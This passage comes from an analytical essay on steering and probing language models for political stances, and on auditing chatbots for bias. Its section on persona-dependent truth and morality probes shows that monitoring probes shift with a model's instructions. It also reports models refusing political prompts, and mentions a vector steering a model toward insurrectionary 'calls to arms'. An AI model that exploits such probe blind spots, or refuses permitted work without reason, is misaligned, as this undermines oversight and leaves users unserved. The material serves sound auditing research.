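| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

The correlations for Llama 3.1 mostly had the opposite sign from those for Llama 2, and in two of the models the sign depended on how many attention heads Zhang changed. Each correlation uses only seven steering strengths and doesn't measure the size of the shift. Nourji's probes predicted American lawmakers' ideology about equally well in all three models, despite these opposite steering effects.

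The second task was a simulated choice between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When told to answer as a liberal, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every steering strength. When told to answer as a conservative, Llama 3.1 responded to steering as expected, Qwen's choices barely changed, and Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right. Zhang suggests that votes may depend on other associations, such as social identity, or that safety training may counteract the steering.

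In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the statements neutrally. Steering tilted the rewrites in the intended direction, but steering to the right also made them less fluent. One leftward rewrite added a reference to "systemic oppression" that the original statement didn't contain. The direction thus transferred well to wording and framing but poorly to a decision.

However, steering can change answers to direct questions. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) shifted models' answers on the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. They steered with mean differences, citing earlier work in which these had worked better than probe weights.

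### Refusals and political features

Some models respond to political steering by refusing to answer. In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B on agree-or-disagree statements about American politics. In an initial test with mean-difference vectors, steering varied Gemma's probability of a liberal answer from nearly 100% to 45%, but Llama's only from 96% to 80%. As Kabir steered harder towards conservative answers, Gemma gave more of them, while Llama mostly refused.

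This is the same Llama model that wrote conservative sentences for Tam. Tam prompted it to continue a sentence, while Kabir prompted it to take a side, and they also used different layers and directions. A stance can evidently be easy to bring out in one format and hard in another.

Kabir's explanation is that Llama has too few political features to argue from a conservative viewpoint. Kabir counted features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Gemma activated 7.3 times as many features per political statement as Llama did.

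That figure overstates the difference in political knowledge because it counts every active feature, whether or not it concerned politics. Depending on the measure, 334 to 368 features in Gemma and 157 to 167 in Llama were more active on one side's answers than the other's, a ratio of about two. The number of active features also depends on how the dictionary was built. Tam, for example, set it to exactly 64. Kabir's two dictionaries had the same number of entries but came from different projects, and Llama's was built for a version of the model without chat training.

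Kabir also switched off 71 political features in Gemma, and refusals rose sharply. This supports the explanation, but switching off 71 unrelated features would have been a useful comparison, since any damage might make a model refuse more. With only two models, many other differences between them could account for the gap.

If Kabir is right, a model might separate a close-knit community's posts very cleanly using a few features for its slang, yet lack the features needed to argue the community's case.

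### Moving a forum's style or its stance

A steering vector built from the difference between r/climateskeptics posts and ordinary climate posts would mix stance, slang and tone, and steering with it might change some of these more than others.

Bas and Novak suspect that steering changes how a model speaks more readily than what it knows. They compared the trait scores they got from steering with those from simply instructing the same model in a prompt:

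| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a vegan or a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak found that steering matched prompting for general dispositions but did much worse for identities that depend on specific knowledge. A forum regular seems closer to the second kind, because imitating one takes knowledge of the forum's usual arguments, such as the one about trace gases, as well as indignation about climate policy. However, Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, and the steered answers were often incoherent, so poor control may account for some of the gap.

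Slang itself may be hard to produce by steering. In Shafran and Geva's formula, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability the model already gives to words expressing the concept. Responsiveness is 0.5 when q is one half and about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand, so a small push has roughly a sixteenth of the effect in the second case if the other factors are equal. In their experiments, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely before steering.

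The phrase "climate alarmism" is rare in ordinary conversation, so gentle steering would probably make the model's output angrier or more doubtful in common words before it made the output sound like a forum member's. If the user had already written in the forum's jargon, the same vector could bring out much more of that jargon. In either case, a change in style would not show that the model's stance had changed.

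*The Geometry of Revolution*, by the political activist micahbornfree, describes the nearest thing to a published steering vector for a small political community. The vector runs from an electoral reformist persona to an insurrectionary anarchist one. It comes from 40 questions that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model processed under both personas, and a slider sets its strength at layer 17 of 36. The model recommends mutual aid and community gardens at 0%, and talks of collapsing illusions and calls to arms at 80%.

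This self-published account by one practitioner includes no comparison with a mainstream division such as Democrats and Republicans, so it can't show that anarchism is unusually easy to steer. The model already served as an activist mentor, which may have made steering easier. The two personas also differ in both rhetoric and strategy, so the slider could be changing either.

To steer more precisely, micahbornfree kept only the 512 of 4,096 dimensions that best separated the personas. Some of these may have been selected by chance, because there were few examples, with only one activation per question and persona. Even if no dimension truly differed between personas, the top eighth would appear to differ by more than about a third of a standard deviation.

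The post also reports that the vector has almost no correlation with a vector for political topics, and concludes that ideology is independent of topic. But both personas answered the same political questions, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what the topic contributes and largely guarantees the near-zero correlation.

The same cancellation could separate a forum's stance from its jargon. A researcher could write pairs of posts that use the same jargon but take opposite positions, and average their differences to get a stance vector. Pairs that take the same position, one in jargon and one in plain English, would give a style vector. The researcher could then add each vector at several strengths and have readers judge each answer's position separately from its wording. If the stance vector changed only the wording, or worked only when the prompt already contained jargon,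 the forum's stance would be less steerable than its clean separation suggested.

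## What a stance probe can tell an auditor

Steering alters a model while it runs. An auditor usually wants to know how a model behaves when nobody has altered it. Suppose a regulator asks whether a chatbot has picked up the views of r/climateskeptics. This could mean any of three questions:

1. Does the model recognise the forum's view in a text that expresses it?
2. Can the model voice the view convincingly when a user asks it to?
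3. Does the model favour the view when nobody has asked it to take a side?

A model that helps moderators should recognise climate scepticism without favouring it. A model may also be able to write a good sceptical essay on request but never produce one without being asked.

An auditor can use a stance probe to answer the first question if the researcher has ruled out slang and membership as explanations. The probe can't settle the other two, which depend on what the model writes. Tam steered one model into writing both for and against Medicare for All, so a model with a readable partisan direction can produce either output. A clean direction also doesn't show that the model trained on much of the forum's text, even though how often facts appear in training text is linked to how linearly a model represents them.

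A probe also requires access to activations. Outside researchers can record these for open models such as Llama, but for closed ones such as Gemini they have to rely on outputs or on the developer's cooperation.

### A persona changes how a model represents words

An auditor fits a probe once and then applies it to new texts. This works only if the model represents the same text in much the same way each time. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether this holds when a prompt gives the model a persona (a character or viewpoint to adopt).

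Their main model was the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it a one-sentence instruction to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they also ran it with no instruction and with an instruction to be a helpful AI assistant.

They put each of the 10,000 most common English words into five short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations from the end of each prompt. After they removed stop words such as "the" and the words they needed for the next step, 9,493 remained.

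Kozlowski and colleagues then built 33 semantic axes, which are directions between opposites such as good and bad or soft and hard. Each axis is the average difference between the activations of opposite words, taken over ten pairs. A word's position on an axis is the cosine of the angle between the word's activation and the axis. They calculated the word activations and the axes separately for each persona.

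With no instruction, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no relation to its position between "good" and "bad" (r = 0.02). The assistant instruction produced only a weak relation (r = 0.21). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (r = 0.79).

Other axes also moved, but less. "Collective" pointed partly towards "strong" under the liberal persona (cosine 0.35) and was nearly at right angles to it under the conservative one. "Hard" pointed partly towards "good" under the conservative persona (cosine 0.29) but not under the liberal one.

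Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven more models, for a total of eight from four families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the cosine between every pair of axes under each persona and subtracted one persona's cosine from the other's, which gave 528 differences per model. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models, so the personas changed the cosines in similar ways in all eight.

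Two small Word2Vec models were trained separately, one on 69 million tokens of liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on the same amount of conservative text. The differences between them had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between personas in the large models. A one-sentence instruction therefore seems to rearrange a large model's concepts somewhat as training on one side's text would. These correlations are slightly weaker evidence than 528 independent data points would provide, because the points are all pairs of the same 33 axes and the liberal–conservative axis changes far more than any other. It would be useful to know how well the models agree without that axis.

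The rearrangement seems to affect the model's behavior. When the researchers pushed activations along one axis and asked the model to rate words on another, the size of the side effect correlated more strongly with the active persona's geometry than with the opposite persona's (0.59 versus 0.44 for the liberal persona, and 0.74 versus 0.57 for the conservative one).

Most of these measurements come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Averaging over all the tokens after the instruction gave the same pattern, but the changes were only about half as large. Some of the effect may therefore reflect what the persona is about to write, rather than how the model processed the word. This doesn't help an auditor much, because probes often read the last token too.

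### Truth and morality probes change with the persona

Kozlowski and colleagues then tested the kind of probes that safety researchers use to monitor models. They fitted truth probes to plain facts and minimally altered falsehoods, such as the statements that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film and that it is a romantic comedy. They fitted morality probes to pairs of everyday actions, such as telling a supervisor honestly that you are sick and lying about being sick. The model had no persona during fitting.

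They used three kinds of classifier: an ordinary linear probe, a probe restricted to eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and one built from the activations of words such as "true" and "false". On new uncontroversial examples, all three were 94–99% accurate on facts and about 99% accurate on actions. Their accuracy barely changed when the model adopted a political persona, except that the sparse autoencoder probe's accuracy on facts fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

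The researchers next ran the same probes on 360 contested claims about topics such as election fraud and climate change, and 300 contested actions related to topics such as abortion and guns. They expected liberals to endorse half of the statements in each set and conservatives to endorse the other half.

For the liberal claims, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three classifiers. The contrast was sharper for conservative moral positions. The median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the classifier.

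Every condition used the same probe weights and statements, so the difference came from the model's activations. The linear and word-based probes mostly moved in the expected direction in the other models too, although Gemma 3 4B's linear truth probe moved significantly in the opposite direction on conservative claims.

Kozlowski and colleagues didn't test a stance probe, so applying their result to one is an inference. A post that calls carbon dioxide a harmless trace gas is against cutting emissions whatever persona the model has adopted. If a probe's score for the post drops when the model plays an environmentalist, an auditor could mistake a change of instructions for a change in the text. The auditor should therefore check the probe under every persona the product uses, including the developer's own standing instructions. Fitting the probe to activations from several personas might help,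 and Kozlowski and colleagues don't rule out a classifier that works well across contexts.

The same sensitivity could help an auditor learn what a model favours. Running a truth probe on a forum's claims, with no persona, might give an early hint of whether the model accepts them. It would only be a hint, because a truth probe should rate some contested claims as true or false on the facts. For example, massive fraud did not occur in the 2020 election, so a low score for the claim that it did isn't evidence of a liberal leaning. The moral positions are a better test because facts alone don't settle them.

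### Most alarms are false when a view is rare

Suppose personas aren't a problem and the probe separates a forum's view from everything else with a d' of 2. If scores follow normal curves, a threshold halfway between the two averages misclassifies about 16% of each class.

An auditor runs the probe on 100,000 texts, of which 1% express the view. The probe correctly flags 841 of those 1,000, but it also flags 15,707 of the other 99,000, so only about 5% of the flagged texts express the view.

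Raising the threshold means the probe wrongly flags fewer texts that don't express the view, but it also misses more texts that do. The table gives the threshold in standard deviations above the average score of texts that don't express the view.

| Threshold | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of the view's texts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (midpoint) | 841 | 15,707 | 5% | 84% |
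| 2 | 500 | 2,252 | 18% | 50% |
| 3 | 159 | 134 | 54% | 16% |

If the threshold is set high enough that half the alarms are correct, the probe misses five out of six of the texts the auditor is looking for. Even for a much better probe, with a d' of 4, only 30% of alarms are correct with the threshold at the midpoint. A base rate of 1% is probably too high for a forum with 43,000 subscribers, since most of the text a popular chatbot processes has nothing to do with climate policy.

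An auditor who only wants to know how common the view is doesn't need each alarm to be right. If the probe flags a share F of all texts, with a hit rate H and a false alarm rate A, the view's share is

(F − A) / (H − A)

In the example, F is 16.5%, H is 84.1% and A is 15.9%, which recovers the 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to A. If every score rises by 0.04 standard deviations and the auditor doesn't know it, the estimate goes from 1% to 2.5%.

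A persona could easily shift scores by half a standard deviation, which would nearly double the false alarms, to about 30,500, and leave only 3% of alarms correct. The AUC would not change, because moving every score equally leaves the ranking of the texts unchanged. So a probe with an excellent published AUC can still need a new threshold for every product that uses it.

### Testing whether a model can voice a community

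Testing whether a model can write as a community's members would requires comparing its writing with theirs. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) did this in *Handle with Care*, using a benchmark called CARE. They collected the most upvoted direct replies, up to five per post, to posts linking to news about COVID-19 in 2020. This gave them 9,947 comments from 207 subreddits.

Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then each wrote one comment per post under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the article. In the second, it also received the subreddit's name. In the third, it received both, plus the subreddit's description of itself, and had to reason about the community's values before writing. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, real and simulated, and the researchers grouped the tones into positive, negative, and neutral or mixed attitudes.

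The subreddit's name helped the models match each community's overall profile, such as how negative its members usually were. The gain was especially large for Gemini 3.1. But the name hardly helped them match reactions to a particular article:

| Source of the comment | Attitude matches | Rank correlation with real attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, article only | 63% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5, with subreddit name | 62% | 0.31 |
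| Gemini 3.1, article only | 59% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1, with subreddit name | 63% | 0.34 |
| Random tone | 40% | −0.01 |
| Most upvoted real comment | 68% | 0.57 |

Wen and colleagues call this a collapse, which is a bit strong for the attitude matches. Even the most upvoted real comment matched only 68% of the time, so 63% is close to the best anyone could expect. The rank correlations support their claim better, since the models are well short of 0.57.

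About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 35–37% of the models' comments when the models had only the article. Adding the description and the reasoning step brought both models down to about 22%. Yet their comments matched the real tones no better than before, so the models had apparently learned how much sarcasm to use but not which comments should have it.

Wen and colleagues also report that the gains were uneven. Adding the subreddit's name made Gemini 3.1's tone more accurate for 95 subreddits and less accurate for 75. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 79 and 85. We should expect roughly these splits even if the name made no difference, because each subreddit contributed only about 11 posts and one extra match changes its score by nine percentage points. Gemini 2.5 also got worse for 103 subreddits and better for 71 when it went from the article alone to the full description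 and reasoning, which is harder to attribute to chance.

CARE doesn't show whether close-knit communities are harder to imitate. Wen and colleagues decline to guess which kinds of community fare worse, but researchers could check by comparing the changes with each subreddit's loyalty rate and jargon scores. They would want far more than 11 posts per subreddit.

A language model can probably imitate a forum regular's typical mood much more easily than the regular's reaction to the day's news. A stance probe wouldn't distinguish these two abilities, because a model could recognise the forum's posts perfectly and still respond sarcastically to an article the regular wouldn't mock.

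### Testing whether a model takes sides

AI developers publish their own tests of political bias, and all the ones discussed here use outputs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

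- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower (better) than older models. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. OpenAI says this rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in 1,000 answered such a question, 0.01% of all responses could be as many as 10% of the responses to slanted questions.

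Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing political sides but ask for the same kind of help. A pair counts as even-handed if the model engages with both prompts in similar depth and quality. Without any standing instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1%.

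Both companies use their own models as graders, which is a weakness if a grader shares the leanings of the model it grades. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on an earlier round of this test, in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

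The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. In 2025, Anthropic scored Grok 4 at 96% for even-handedness and GPT-5 at 89% (Fortune, 2025). A year later, the research studio Convovo asked newer versions of both to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races, and told them not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%.

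The versions differ, so this doesn't prove the even-handedness scores were wrong. But a model could help both sides equally well and still choose the same party whenever someone forced it to choose.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives this objection some independent support. In that study, 160 American users asked election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms. Two AI judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

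The project found a slight slant, and its direction depended on the user. When ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was on, its answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The project describes these results as preliminary, but they mean that an auditor with a fresh account may not see what ordinary users see. A regular on r/climateskeptics might get slightly more sceptical answers about the climate than the auditor does, although the study didn't test this.

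We would learn little about a small forum from any of these tests. OpenAI drew its topics from the main American party platforms and prominent cultural disputes, and Anthropic's pairs contrast opposing sides of the political spectrum. A model that had absorbed the views of a few thousand people on an obscure question could pass both.

### Fringe views stand out and mainstream leanings pass as neutral

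A stance probe can miss mainstream opinion even when it is very common. The probe compares texts with a baseline, which usually consists of news, encyclopedia articles or ordinary web pages. Fringe writing differs from these in wording as well as opinion, but mainstream opinion may hardly differ from them at all.

The South African vaccine tweets illustrate how large this effect could be. By the earlier estimates, anti-vaccine users were separated from news accounts by a d' of about 4.0, and pro-vaccine users by about 2.6. If an auditor set a separate detector for each view so that it wrongly flagged 1% of news accounts, the detectors would catch about 95% of the anti-vaccine users and 61% of the pro-vaccine users. On the worse of the two scales for pro-vaccine users, where d' was 0.9, the detector would catch only 8% of them. The auditor would then find most of the anti-vaccine users and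 few of the pro-vaccine users, however many of each there were. The asymmetry was less consistent in the American tweets, so I wouldn't expect the gap to be this large everywhere.

Kozlowski and colleagues' results show a subtler version of the problem, in which a model's political leaning appears in its judgements of particular claims but not in its associations with the word "liberal". With no persona, "liberal" and "good" were unrelated in Llama 3.1 8B, so an auditor who checked only that relation would have concluded that the model was neutral. But the truth and morality probes rated most of the liberal positions as true or acceptable, and the model's answers also tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones.

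What counts as neutral also depends on the auditor's point of view. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The same texts might look left-wing to an American auditor, because the middle of the US Congress differs from the middle of the Swedish parliament.

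Paired tests partly avoid the need for a neutral baseline because they compare two sides with each other. An auditor could test a forum's position this way by asking a model to help argue for it and for the opposite position, wording each request once in the forum's jargon and once in plain English. If the model gave less help with the opposite position only when the request used the jargon, the auditor would have found a bias against a way of writing.

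A probe that has partly learned a community's slang could also harm people who use the slang without sharing the stance. It will flag dissenting members, journalists who quote the forum, and people who use its terms to argue against it. Collecting more of a person's posts doesn't fix this, and can make it worse. Suppose a dissenter's slang gives their posts an average score of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags scores above 1. It will flag any one post 69% of the time. If the auditor averages 16 independent posts, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.25, and the probe flags the dissenter 98% of the time.

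Averaging removes random errors, but this person's slang pushes every post in the same direction.
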